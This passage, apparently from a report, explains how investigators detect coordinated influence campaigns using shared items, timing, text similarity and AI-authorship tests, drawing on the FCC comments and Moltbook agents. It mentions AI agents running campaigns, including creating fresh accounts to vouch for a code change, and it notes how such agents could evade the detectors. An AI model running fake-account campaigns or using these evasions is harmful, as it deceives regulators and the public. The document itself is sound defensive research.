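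The method starts with a two-column list in which each row records one account's use of one item. It keeps the account column fixed and shuffles the items at random. An account that shared 40 links still has 40 afterwards, and a link with 300 uses still has 300, but the shuffle removes any pattern in which accounts shared which links. Any remaining similarity between accounts is due only to how active the accounts are and how popular the items are.

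Shuffling the whole list often enough for every pair would take too long. Silva and colleagues therefore approximate it by drawing items at random for accounts of each activity level, in proportion to the items' popularity. They make *B* = 100,000 draws for each combination of two activity levels and compare the simulated similarities with the observed one. If *β* of them are at least as high, the pair's *p*-value is

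*p* = (1 + *β*) / (1 + *B*)

For example, if *β* = 499, *p* is 500 / 100,001, or about 0.5 percent. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator prevents a *p*-value of zero, which no finite number of draws could justify. The smallest possible value is about 1 in 100,000.

Silva and colleagues calculated *p*-values separately for reposted posts, hashtags and links, so each pair of accounts can have three. They tried combining these by taking the minimum and by multiplying. If the values are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.3, the minimum is 0.04, which ignores the other two. The product is 0.0006, so several mildly surprising overlaps can combine into a strong signal.

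Each account then needs a score that summarises its links to all its partners, the accounts with which it shares at least one item. Silva and colleagues again tried the minimum and the product. They also tried two methods that first discard links with a combined value above 0.05, then either count the account's remaining links or measure how central the account is in the remaining network. Two ways of combining items and four ways of scoring accounts make eight variants of the detector.

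The combined scores are useful for ranking accounts, but they are not calibrated probabilities. For a pair with nothing suspicious behind it, the product of three independent *p*-values would be 0.0006 or less about 2 percent of the time, not 0.06 percent. Multiplying across partners distorts the scale much further. An account with 200 partners and an ordinary *p*-value of 0.5 for each would score about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

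The evidence is also not independent. Somebody who follows Cuban politics will probably use political hashtags and repost political accounts, so two of the *p*-values may reflect one interest. If two of an account's partners resemble each other, the second adds little evidence. Silva and colleagues do not correct for this dependence or for the number of tests, so a platform that flags every account with a score below 0.001 cannot assume it will wrongly flag only one innocent account in 1,000.

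### Results on exposed campaigns

Silva and colleagues tested the eight variants on data from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024), which pairs accounts from 26 information operations with control accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates. Nine of the operations had enough active accounts for the test. They comprised about 152,000 accounts and 19 million posts.

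The best variant multiplied *p*-values across both items and partners. Its mean AUC was about 0.75, but results for individual operations ranged from almost perfect to worse than guessing.

| Operation | Campaign accounts scored | Control accounts scored | AUC of the best variant | Range over all eight variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 of 578 | 104 of 6,327 | 1.00 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
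| Cuba | 428 of 503 | 1,505 of 30,099 | 0.97 | 0.84 to 0.98 |
| Ecuador | 227 of 786 | 358 of 21,137 | 0.93 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 of 3,658 | 450 of 10,545 | 0.88 | 0.55 to 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 of 210 | 113 of 2,240 | 0.76 | 0.52 to 0.79 |
| China 1 | 124 of 699 | 1,106 of 42,120 | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| Iran 4 | 227 of 2,519 | 283 of 7,612 | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.79 |
| Iran 1 | 313 of 660 | 416 of 5,015 | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.60 |
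| Iran 6 | 148 of 209 | 700 of 16,885 | 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.56 |

The Venezuelan operation was probably easy to detect because its accounts almost never reposted or replied. Of their roughly 985,000 posts, 1,416 were reposts and five were replies. The control accounts made about 261,000 posts, well over half of them reposts.

For Iran 6, the best variant ranked a random control account above a random campaign account about two times in three. Reversing the ranking would have worked better, but an investigator without labels wouldn't know to do that. Silva and colleagues don't explain the result. The control accounts may have included coordinated groups. Seckin and colleagues warn that popular hashtags can bring in spammers, who then count as organic in the data. Shared interests could also have pushed control accounts up the ranking, since the null model doesn't account for topics or communities.

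The detector scored fewer than 10,000 of the 152,000 accounts, because Silva and colleagues excluded those with too few posts or too few items in common with others. About half of the campaign accounts passed these filters, but less than 4 percent of the control accounts did. In the Chinese operation, more than four in five campaign accounts never received a score, so no cut-off could have flagged them. The filters also raised the share of campaign accounts in the test from about 6 percent to about 50 percent. Precision would be much lower on a platform where campaign accounts are rare.

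Part of this imbalance comes from how Seckin and colleagues collected the data. They had each campaign account's complete history, sometimes covering many years, but cut off the control accounts' timelines at 100 posts, so campaign accounts had more opportunity to overlap with others. The null model adjusts for activity within each pair, but multiplying across partners still favours accounts with many partners. Some of the detector's success may come from recognising accounts with longer records.

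A large campaign can also hide itself by making its items popular, because the null model takes each item's popularity from the same data it is testing. In the UAE data, 2,822 of the 3,272 scored accounts belonged to the campaign, so a link they all promoted would look like a link everybody shares.

The labels are also limited because they come from operations that Twitter removed several years ago. People largely ran these operations, although often with software that posted for them. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, found 3,877 different apps in the records of 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. A scheduling app can publish one message from many accounts, but an AI agent, unlike the app, could decide to share different links from each account because identical ones might look suspicious. High scores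 on the old operations are therefore only indirect evidence about campaigns run by AI agents.

### Merging several networks

Some members of a campaign may repost a politician while others spread links to a website, so a network built from one kind of item would miss part of the group. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) compares separate networks built from reposted posts, links, hashtag sequences, similar texts and very fast reposts, using operations from six countries. The network of shared links included 94 percent of the Russian campaign accounts but only 44 percent of the Cuban ones. The network of reposted posts included 94 percent of the Cuban accounts and 59 percent of the Russian ones.

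Luceri and colleagues then merged the five networks, linking two accounts if any of the five linked them. The merged network included between 84 and 97 percent of the campaign accounts in each country. These figures are not the detector's recall, because the network can also include organic accounts, which the detector still has to tell apart from campaign accounts.

Earlier detectors had relied on the strength of individual links. Using thresholds from earlier work, Luceri and colleagues obtained average AUCs of only 0.47 to 0.61, depending on the kind of item. With thresholds tuned to the labelled data, the averages rose to between 0.52 and 0.72. They did better by judging accounts on their position in the network. Their measure, eigenvector centrality, gives an account a high value if its neighbours also have high values:

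*v*(*a*) = (1 / *λ*) × Σ *v*(*b*), summed over all accounts *b* linked to *a*

where *λ* is a constant that makes the equations consistent. Fifty accounts that all resemble one another slightly can score highly on this measure even if no two of them are exceptionally alike. Two friends who share everything with each other and nothing with anyone else will score low.

Ranking accounts by centrality in the merged network gave an average AUC of 0.83. Luceri and colleagues also trained a classifier on each account's position in that network, and it reached an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 96 percent. But they randomly split accounts from the same operations between the training and test sets, so the result shows only how well a platform could find the rest of a campaign after catching part of it.

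In a harder test, Luceri and colleagues trained the classifier on accounts active in earlier years and used it to find campaign accounts that became active later. Precision was almost perfect, and the F1 score passed 0.70 by 2017. This test is closer to real use, although the later accounts may have belonged to operations represented in the training data.

Pote and colleagues later found that merging made the networks too dense for centrality to separate campaign accounts from organic ones well. In their data from 26 operations, the merged networks contained at least 60 percent of all possible links, because one trivial overlap in any kind of item is enough to create a link.

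They used a null model to remove links that chance could explain from each network, then combined the networks. For each pair of accounts, they counted the kinds of evidence that still linked the two significantly, and scored each account by the highest count among its pairs. With five kinds of evidence, the median AUC was only 0.56. Adding the app from which each account posted raised it to 0.64 and improved the results for every operation except the Cuban one. X no longer gives outside researchers this information, so only X can still use it.

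These averages can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies grouped or selected operations differently. Luceri and colleagues combined operations by country, Silva and colleagues required at least 50 campaign accounts, and Pote and colleagues included operations with as few as four. Still, the contrast suggests that the 0.83 from the merged network depends on favourable data.

A shared app can also create a false connection between accounts. Pote and colleagues found Russian and Venezuelan campaign accounts in a single group because both had used Twibble.io, a commercial service that posts news feeds automatically. They had no other evidence that the two operations were working together. Unrelated organisations that rent the same AI agent service could end up linked in the same way.

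If a network merges different kinds of action, a campaign can exploit this by adding irrelevant activity, so that its accounts overlap with many strangers. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) keep each kind of action in its own layer and search for groups across the layers. Liking hundreds of random posts then adds noise to one layer without hiding the links that the accounts share in another. They also give popular items less weight, dividing the weight of each shared item by the number of other accounts that used it. An item used by two accounts counts fully, while one used by 101 accounts counts for a hundredth as much. The method also gives more weight to actions close together in time.

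Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 detectors on the 26 labelled operations. Their own detector had the best average rank, 3.12, on a precision measure they devised to reward large, accurate groups. A simpler detector that looked only at which accounts were mentioned at similar times was close behind at 3.38, and its average rank across all six measures was better than theirs. Counting shared reposts came last and failed on the Iranian operations. No single kind of item worked reliably everywhere, so an investigator who doesn't know how a campaign operates has good reason to examine several kinds.

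A null model also offers some protection against irrelevant activity. Suppose two campaign accounts share the same 10 links, and each adds 90 unrelated links that the other does not share. If all links have equal weight, the accounts' cosine similarity is 10 / 100 = 0.1, which a strict threshold would ignore. But if 10,000 equally popular links are circulating, two independent accounts with 100 links each would have one in common on average, and ten or more in common less than once in ten million pairs. The campaign accounts' overlap would therefore still stand out against the null model, despite the extra links.

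### Why one letter is not enough

All these detectors need repeated acts by the same accounts. Silva and colleagues included only accounts that had made at least ten posts of the relevant kind and used at least ten different items. They also ignored items that fewer than ten accounts had used. If an organiser has nine accounts promote an obscure website and nobody else shares it, the filters remove every link to that website before the analysis begins.

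Letters to a regulator rarely supply such a history. If every writer sends one letter about the same rule, the rule is the only item, so every pair of writers has a cosine similarity of 1. Each pair's *p*-value is also 1, because shuffling identical items changes nothing.

The accounts that vouched for the code change in the myNetwork incident pose the same problem, because an agent can create new accounts for each target. That leaves only the timing and content of their messages to compare.

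## Timing signals: which accounts act at the same moments

An account created for a single target has no history of shared links, but its messages still have timestamps. Investigators use these in three ways. They count how often two accounts take the same action within a set period, such as reposting the same message within a minute of each other. They look for bursts, in which many accounts suddenly act on one target, as when a rush of orders reveals a pump-and-dump scheme. They also check the timing of a single account's posts, because software that runs on a timer may leave regular gaps between them.

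### How often accounts coincide by chance

Suppose two unconnected accounts each comment 20 times over 30 days, at random moments. That gives 20 × 20 = 400 ways to pair a comment from one with a comment from the other. Two comments coincide if one falls within five minutes before or after the other, a span of 10 minutes out of the 43,200 in the month. The expected number of coincidences is

400 × 10 / 43,200 ≈ 0.09

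so most such pairs never coincide. But 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, which together produce about 46,000 coincidences. The number for each pair roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare, independent events. It gives each pair a chance of about 1 in 8,000 of coinciding three or more times, so about 60 pairs will do so. An investigator who took three coincidences as proof of a plan could accuse up to 120 innocent people.

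Real accounts act at the same moment more often than this, because people keep similar hours and react to the same news. The last two rows below each change one assumption in the example.

| Assumption | Expected coincidences per pair | Coincidences among 1,000 accounts | Pairs with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone comments at random moments | 0.09 | 46,000 | 60 |
| Everyone comments only during the same eight hours of the day | 0.28 | 139,000 | 1,450 |
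| Random moments, except that each account makes one comment within an hour of the same news story | 0.25 | 126,000 | 370 |

Accounts that keep the same hours produce three times as many coincidences, but over 20 times as many pairs with three or more coincidences. A threshold that works for accounts spread around the world could therefore fail badly for accounts in one city.

An investigator can account for daily routines by shifting one account's record by a whole number of days and recounting how often the two accounts coincide. The shift preserves the account's usual hours but breaks up any real synchrony. If two accounts coincide 12 times in the true record and never more than three times in the shifted ones, routine alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Both accounts could still be reacting to the same news, since a story breaks on a particular day.

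Most detectors also require the accounts to act on the same object. If the comments in the first row were spread evenly over 1,000 posts, only about 46 of the 46,000 coincidences would involve the same post. But comments are never spread that evenly, and many unrelated accounts comment on new or popular posts at about the same time.

### Choosing a time window

Researchers have used time windows ranging from one second to a week, often without much justification. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested how much the choice matters on 14 information operations from the labelled collection by Seckin and colleagues. They tried windows of 10 seconds, 1 minute, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours, 12 hours and 1 day. Within each window, they linked accounts that reposted the same post. They then merged the links from every two consecutive windows and used the Louvain algorithm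 to find groups.

Precision, here the share of a group's members who belonged to the campaign, was often very high with the shortest windows. It generally fell as the windows grew longer, because longer windows also link campaign accounts to ordinary users who repost the same popular item hours later. Longer windows also produced many more groups. In one Chinese operation, the average number of groups rose from 2.9 with ten-second windows to 38 with one-hour windows and 576 with one-day windows.

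Short windows miss slow campaigns. More than 80 percent of even the short windows contained a group made up mainly of campaign accounts in the Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria operations, but almost none did in the Armenian operation and one of the Venezuelan operations. Recall can hardly be high in a short window, because Panayiotou and colleagues define it as the share of all the campaign's accounts that appear in any group, and few of those accounts will repost anything in a given ten seconds.

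The precision results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they cover only windows in which at least one group consisted mainly of campaign accounts. They exclude false alarms in all other windows, which an investigator without labels would also have to deal with.

Panayiotou and colleagues tried overlapping the windows by 50 and 80 percent and found only small changes in precision and recall. In theory, overlap should help, because two reposts at 10:59:58 and 11:00:02 fall into different hourly windows despite being four seconds apart. They point out that merging consecutive windows may already have provided part of this benefit, so the finding may not apply to detectors that skip this step.

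No single time window suited all 14 campaigns. Iannucci and colleagues avoid having to pick one by using gradual time weighting. But an organiser can spread the accounts' posts over several days, and then any detector that depends on accounts acting at the same time doesn't work.

### Bursts on one target

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is useful for studying bursts because its agents act quickly and in public. Mukherjee and colleagues collected 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments by 11,874 agents between 28 January and 26 February 2026. By default, they counted it as a coordination episode when at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same item within ten minutes. They merged overlapping windows into one episode and considered only the period soon after the item appeared.

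The paper reports 5,479 episodes on posts, with an average of almost nine agents each, and 98.33 percent of them lasted less than 24 hours. It also gives an average duration of four minutes, which cannot be an ordinary mean, because the other 1.67 percent lasted at least 24 hours (1,440 minutes) each and would alone raise the mean to at least 24 minutes. The figures for comments have a similar problem, with an average of 4.15 agents per episode although the rule requires at least five.

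Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether bursts go with wider attention by comparing posts that had a burst with posts that had none, from the same community and about the same time. Posts with a burst received 506 percent more engagement in their first five days, or about six times as much. They also appeared 243 percent more often in 31 snapshots of Moltbook's feeds, taken roughly twice a day. The increase in engagement ranged from 352 to 506 percent across six versions of the rule for identifying a burst, which required three, five or seven agents to act within five or ten minutes.

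Some of this difference follows from the definition. A post counts as coordinated only if at least five agents act on it within ten minutes, and the average post in the data had fewer than two comments, so the coordinated posts were bound to look busier. Interesting posts also attract both an early burst and later attention, whether or not anyone organised the burst. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the results as associations and do not claim that coordination caused the extra engagement.

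Unconnected agents could easily satisfy the rule. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that the rate of comments on a Moltbook post is roughly proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the post's age. At that rate, about equal numbers of comments arrive in minutes 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000. A post that received 15 comments over that whole period would get about five of them by the tenth minute. If five different agents wrote them, the post would meet the rule for a coordination episode even if the agents had not coordinated.

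Many of the agents were also connected for an innocent reason. The X account of Moltbook's creator was linked to 2,328 of them, which the creator used for maintenance and testing, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. Excluding accounts of this kind reduced the difference in engagement to 365 percent and the difference in feed appearances to 105 percent.

Mukherjee and colleagues also provide labels for training detectors. A post gets a positive label if Moltbook marked it as spam and it attracted a burst, and an agent gets one if it repeatedly joined such bursts. They warn that these labels are weak substitutes for ground truth, since moderators may act late, miss spam or be biased, and no human reviewer has checked the labels. The lack of a positive label also doesn't confirm that an agent is innocent. A detector trained on the labels would partly learn to predict what Moltbook's moderators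 remove.

A burst is even harder to interpret for someone who can examine only one discussion. Suppose a proposed code change normally gets one comment a day, and a stranger endorses it within five minutes of a warning. If comments arrived at random, the chance of one arriving in any given five minutes would be about 1 in 290. But code-sharing sites notify people who follow a discussion, so honest bystanders also tend to reply soon after a new message.

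The evidence is much stronger when the same accounts keep appearing together. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes four Moltbook accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, 32 percent of all comments in the first part of the data. Almost all of their comments with a usable date were posted on 5 February. At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. They typically reached a new post about 12 minutes after it appeared. If each had arrived independently after a random delay averaging 12 minutes, the median gap would have been about eight minutes.

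The four accounts on Moltbook stood out because they arrived together hundreds of times. Speed alone would have been weak evidence. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found that only about one Moltbook comment in ten received a direct reply, but half of the first replies came within 4.55 seconds. In technical communities the median was 104 seconds, so even on one platform an investigator needs a separate baseline for each kind of discussion.

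Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. The timing makes a common controller likely, though nobody has confirmed it. The four accounts' comments varied more than those of other accounts, which Li says could mean either several operators or one who deliberately varied the text. A search for copied wording would probably have missed the connection.

### The rhythm of one account

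Agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at set intervals. At each wake-up, called a heartbeat, the agent checks for anything that needs attention and decides whether to act. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site at intervals of at least four hours. Li reasoned that an agent acting on its own should therefore post at regular intervals, and that manual prompting by a person would interrupt the pattern.

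The measure is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = *s* / *m*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps and *m* their mean. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 0.8, which gives a CoV of 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also have a mean of 4, but their standard deviation is 6, so the CoV is 1.5. Posting at completely random moments gives a value of about 1.

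Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation and values above 1 as a sign of human involvement. By this standard, 15.3 percent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts were autonomous, 54.8 percent were under human influence and the rest were unclear. The other 82 percent of all accounts had posted too little to classify, as accounts created for one campaign often would.

Irregular posting is poor evidence that a human runs an account, because an agent may not post every time it wakes. If an agent wakes at regular intervals and posts at a random fraction *p* of its wake-ups, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that wakes exactly every four hours and posts one time in five has a CoV of √0.8, or about 0.89. Its CoV would fall below 0.5 only if it posted at more than three out of four wake-ups.

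Other studies of Moltbook found irregular timing to be normal among busy agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 99 of the 100 most active long-lived agents acted in irregular bursts followed by long silences, and suggests that software was sending their actions in batches. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that none of the 20 most active agents posted and commented evenly around the clock, and that several did most of it within two to six hours of the day. OpenClaw can restrict heartbeats to chosen hours, such as 9:00 to 22:00 in New York, so this pattern need not indicate a person who sleeps.

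Li's main support for the classification comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline and forced owners to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But the share of regular accounts also rose, from 9.2 percent before the shutdown to 47.9 percent in the days after it. Li counts this as support too and says timer-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration. However, the reset had supposedly affected every agent.

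The dates of the shutdown are also uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times given are almost 68 hours apart. In a separate archive, Eziz found comments from early on 2 February, more than a day before Li's restart time. Li also acknowledges not knowing how any of the accounts were actually run. The method can identify accounts that post on a regular schedule, but it has not been shown to identify accounts run by people.

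### When unrelated agents keep the same schedule

Unrelated agents can act at the same moment because their owners chose the same convenient hour. GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification* explains that developers often schedule automated jobs for midnight or the start of an hour. Two unrelated agents that each post at exactly 7:00 every day will coincide 30 times in 30 days, compared with about 0.2 times on average if each posted once a day at a random time.

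Software companies spread scheduled jobs out, but usually by too little to keep them from clustering in time. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, its scheduler delays jobs that recur at the start of an hour by up to five minutes, but runs a job set for a specific hour, such as 7:00, exactly on time. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes a similar delay of a few minutes for scheduled tasks in its coding agent.

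In both systems, each job keeps the same delay from one run to the next. For example, two hourly OpenClaw jobs with delays of 40 seconds and 3 minutes will start 140 seconds apart every hour, so a detector with a five-minute window may link them every time they post. The nearly constant gap could even look like one script moving from account to account, although differences in how long the agents take to write would make the gap vary somewhat.

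Comments across Moltbook as a whole showed little sign of synchronized timing. Eziz measured how strongly they clustered at the same point in a four-hour cycle, on a scale from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (perfect synchrony), and found a value of 0.03. With more than 220,000 comments, this was statistically significant but far too small to matter in practice. Agents probably started their four-hour cycles at different times, which spread out their activity.

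That result does not rule out smaller groups on a shared schedule. The score would also miss agents that all posted at the start of every hour, because four equal peaks in a four-hour cycle cancel out. The agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) are an example of a group on a shared schedule. They all followed the same instruction file on Moltbook and normally woke every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions each in a week. A timing detector would be right to link them, because one research team set their schedule. But the study compared personalities, models and safety instructions, and shared timing alone would not show whether the agents were part of an influence campaign.

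Agents on the same schedule can therefore look coordinated when they have no shared plan, so their choice of targets is a better test than their timing. Suppose two agents wake at 7:00 each day and each comments on one of 50 new posts. If they choose at random, they will pick the same post on an average of 0.6 days out of 30. The probability that they match on ten or more days is about 2 in 10 billion.

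The calculation is too simple if both agents read a feed that puts the same post at the top. An investigator can allow for this by applying the shuffle that Silva and colleagues used for shared links, but only to what agents did between, say, 7:00 and 7:05. If a pair still shares far more targets than it does in the shuffled data, neither the schedule nor the posts' popularity explains the overlap. As with shared links, the test loses power if most of the agents active in those five minutes belong to the campaign.

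## Content signals: which accounts say the same things

Someone who writes to a regulator only once leaves no pattern of shared links or posting times, but an investigator can still compare the letter with the others. The strictest comparison matches only exact copies, while the loosest also matches letters that make the same argument in different words. Looser comparisons are harder to evade by rewriting, but they also match more letters from honest people who happen to agree.

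### Matching words

To find exact copies, a program usually removes differences in capital letters, spacing and punctuation, then compares the remaining text. One detector in *TeleTwin* links two Telegram channels if they post the same text within an hour of each other. It ignores forwarded messages because Telegram openly labels them. Exact matching needs no similarity threshold, but it misses copies in which even one word has been changed.

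Near-duplicate tests allow for small edits. A common method breaks each text into overlapping sequences of words, called shingles. With four-word shingles, "please reject the new rule" gives "please reject the new" and "reject the new rule". The Jaccard coefficient is the number of shingles two texts share, divided by the total number of distinct shingles across both texts. Stanford NLP's guide to finding duplicate web pages gives 0.9 as an example threshold.

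Suppose a 100-word letter contains 97 different four-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle replaces four of them, so the two versions share 93 of 101 distinct shingles, a coefficient of 0.92. Changing a second word elsewhere lowers it to 89 of 105, or 0.85, which is below the threshold. If someone changes every fourth word, the versions share no shingles, even though three quarters of the words are the same.

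Studies of social media have used looser thresholds. *TeleTwin* counts single words and word pairs, gives more weight to rare ones, and treats two posts as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least 0.6 and they appear within six hours of each other. *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020) compares strings of characters instead, with a threshold of 0.7 and a short time window. These tests catch more heavily edited copies, but they still miss copies in which a writer has replaced most of the words.

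A template is a text with gaps for interchangeable words. Swapping synonyms breaks up the shingles, but the fixed wording stays in the same places in every letter. Investigators can find it by grouping similar texts and extracting the phrases that each group shares. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) describes a program that does this for escort advertisements, where shared phrases may reveal that one organisation is behind many ads. *InfoShield* (Lee, Vajiac and colleagues, 2021) describes another, designed to find small groups of near-duplicates in very large collections of such ads. The results depend on how alike two texts must be to join a group, and there is no standard threshold. The method fails if an organiser has every sentence rewritten, because no fixed wording is left to extract.

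### Matching meanings and arguments

Consider two invented letters about a factory:

> My daughter's asthma has worsened since the plant opened. Please refuse its request to run at night.

> Ever since that factory started up, our little girl struggles to breathe. The operator should not get permission for overnight shifts.

The letters make the same complaint and the same request, but they contain 35 different words between them and share only "since", "the" and "to". Their Jaccard coefficient for single words is 3/35, or about 0.09, and they have no sequence of two or more words in common.

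A semantic test can match them because it compares meanings. A language model converts each letter into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If the letters' vectors were (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1), their cosine similarity would be

(2 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (3 × 3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

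where each 3 is the length of a vector. *TeleTwin* uses a threshold of 0.85 and a window of six hours. Luceri and colleagues used 0.7, as did *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), which compares texts posted within a day of each other and drops those under four words. All three use multilingual models, so they can match a text with its translation. Two models may score the same pair of texts differently, however, so a threshold chosen for one may not suit another.

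Paraphrasing affects semantic similarity much less than it affects word overlap, but two texts can also score as similar because they share a subject. Suppose a third resident writes that the factory gave her son a job and should be allowed to run at night. If her letter's vector were (2, −1, 2), its similarity to the first letter would be 7/9, or 0.78. It would pass the 0.7 threshold despite asking for the opposite decision. These numbers are invented, but language models can give high similarity scores to opposing opinions on the same subject.

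An investigator therefore needs to know how similar independent letters on the subject usually are. Suppose 1 percent of the pairs in an earlier consultation scored above 0.85. A new consultation with 200 letters has 19,900 pairs, so about 199 would score above 0.85 without any campaign. Twenty letters written by one agent would add at most 190 more. A group of 20 letters that all matched one another would be more suspicious than a high total, although honest letters about the most common complaint may also closely resemble one another.

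Accounts that post more also have more chances to match. Luceri and colleagues link two accounts if they have posted at least one pair of similar tweets, and two accounts with 200 tweets each have 40,000 pairs that could match. *TeleTwin* adjusts for this by dividing the number of matching pairs by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts. Forty matches between two news channels with 1,000 posts each give a score of 0.04, while 20 matches between two channels with 50 posts each give 0.4. Without the adjustment, large news channels covering the same events ranked above the campaign channels.

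The loosest test compares the arguments in each letter. The data analysis firm Quid grouped comments to a US regulator in 2014 by their common arguments, though it did so to study public opinion rather than to look for a campaign (KCUR, 2014). *TeleTwin* counts a post as restating a campaign's story if its similarity to one of the campaign's posts from the previous 24 hours is at least 0.80. This method still compares whole posts instead of separate claims, and there is no standard rule for how many claims must match.

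The order of arguments could provide further evidence. Suppose there are 12 common arguments against the factory, and each of 200 writers uses five, chosen and ordered at random. About 25 pairs of letters would use the same five arguments, but any given pair would have only a 1 in 95,040 chance of using the same five in the same order. Ten letters with an identical sequence would be very hard to explain by chance. However, people often take their arguments from the same article or leaflet and keep its order. An AI agent can also evade the test by varying the arguments and their order in each letter.

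### The 2017 net-neutrality comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all data alike. It received 21.7 million public comments electronically during the comment period from 27 April to 30 August, according to Pew Research Center (2017).

Form letters were easy to spot in the previous consultation, in 2014. They made up 76 percent of the comments, and about 700,000 supporters of net neutrality sent identical text, according to the Technology Policy Institute. In 2017 the share was 90 percent, and the letters were harder to recognise because their words and phrases varied.

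There were early signs that some senders were not real. Fortune (2017) reported in May that the researcher Fossett checked the names on 1,000 of the suspicious comments and found almost 76 percent in online lists of hacked email accounts. But real people also wrote similar comments. After the comedian John Oliver asked his television audience to support the existing rules, many comments contained phrases he had suggested.

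In November the data scientist Jeff Kao published an analysis of more than 22 million comments. He found that over 17 million were duplicates or near-duplicates, but many came from legitimate campaigns that supplied text for real people to send (Fortune, 2017). Kao also clustered the comments by similar language. In the largest cluster supporting repeal, every comment was unique, but their tone, language and meaning hardly varied, according to The Stranger.

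Any one of the comments could pass for a personal opinion, and their shared template became obvious only when Kao compared them in bulk. In the version of the template that Quartz printed, a comment might "urge", "recommend" or "ask" the FCC to "rescind", "overturn" or "undo" the rules, and the rest of the text varied in the same way. The alternatives in that version can produce about 945,000 different letters. Kao found 1.3 million such comments, so the full template must have had more alternatives if every comment was unique.

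Kao also identified about 800,000 comments that were neither form letters nor suspected fakes (Stanford CIS, 2018). About 99 percent of them supported net neutrality, according to Engadget's *Over 1.3 million anti-net neutrality FCC comments are likely fakes* (2017). That figure is a poor measure of public opinion because it leaves out everyone who sincerely signed a form letter.

A template alone does not prove that comments are fake, since 1.3 million real people could have used a website that varied the wording. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) describes two surveys that tested this by asking the supposed senders. The Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 people, and 72 percent said they had not posted the comments in their names. Startup Policy Lab approached a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who replied, 88 percent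 of supposed repeal supporters denied submitting the comment, compared with 4 percent of supposed net neutrality supporters. People whose names had been misused may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower.

An investigation by New York Attorney General Letitia James, published in May 2021, found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). About 8.5 million came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry, and a single college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student's comments supported net neutrality, so there were millions of fake comments on both sides. Startup Policy Lab's survey showed little sign of this, probably because commenters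 with invented identities could not respond.

The industry campaign had hired lead generators, companies that collect the details of potential customers. Three of them (Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media) agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law, according to Law&Crime.

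Kao compared the public texts and showed within months that 1.3 million comments had a common source. But he could not tell from the texts whether the people named on the comments had agreed to send them, or who had paid for the campaign. Official investigators established both, though their report came almost four years after the comment period.

Schneier on Security (2021) argues that the fraud came to light because it was relatively crude, and that AI can now generate convincing comments in large numbers. An AI agent could have written 1.3 million letters without a template, but the misuse of real names would have been no harder to find, because the surveys relied on the supposed senders rather than the wording.

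### Whether AI wrote a text is a separate question

A program that only swapped synonyms was enough to generate the 2017 comments from their template. A modern test for AI authorship could correctly classify that template as human writing even though the comments were coordinated.

Even the question of authorship is hard to answer for short texts. Many detectors calculate how predictable each token is to a language model and average the results. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens are roughly 150 English words. An average over few tokens varies more, just as ten coin tosses are more likely than 200 to give 70 percent heads. If a detector's threshold gives a false-positive rate of *α* at length *n*₀, its rate at length *n* is approximately

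1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n* / *n*₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the value at which Φ equals 1 − *α*. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derived this formula for detectors whose average score on human text does not change with length. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts at 200 tokens would flag about 12 percent at 50 tokens.

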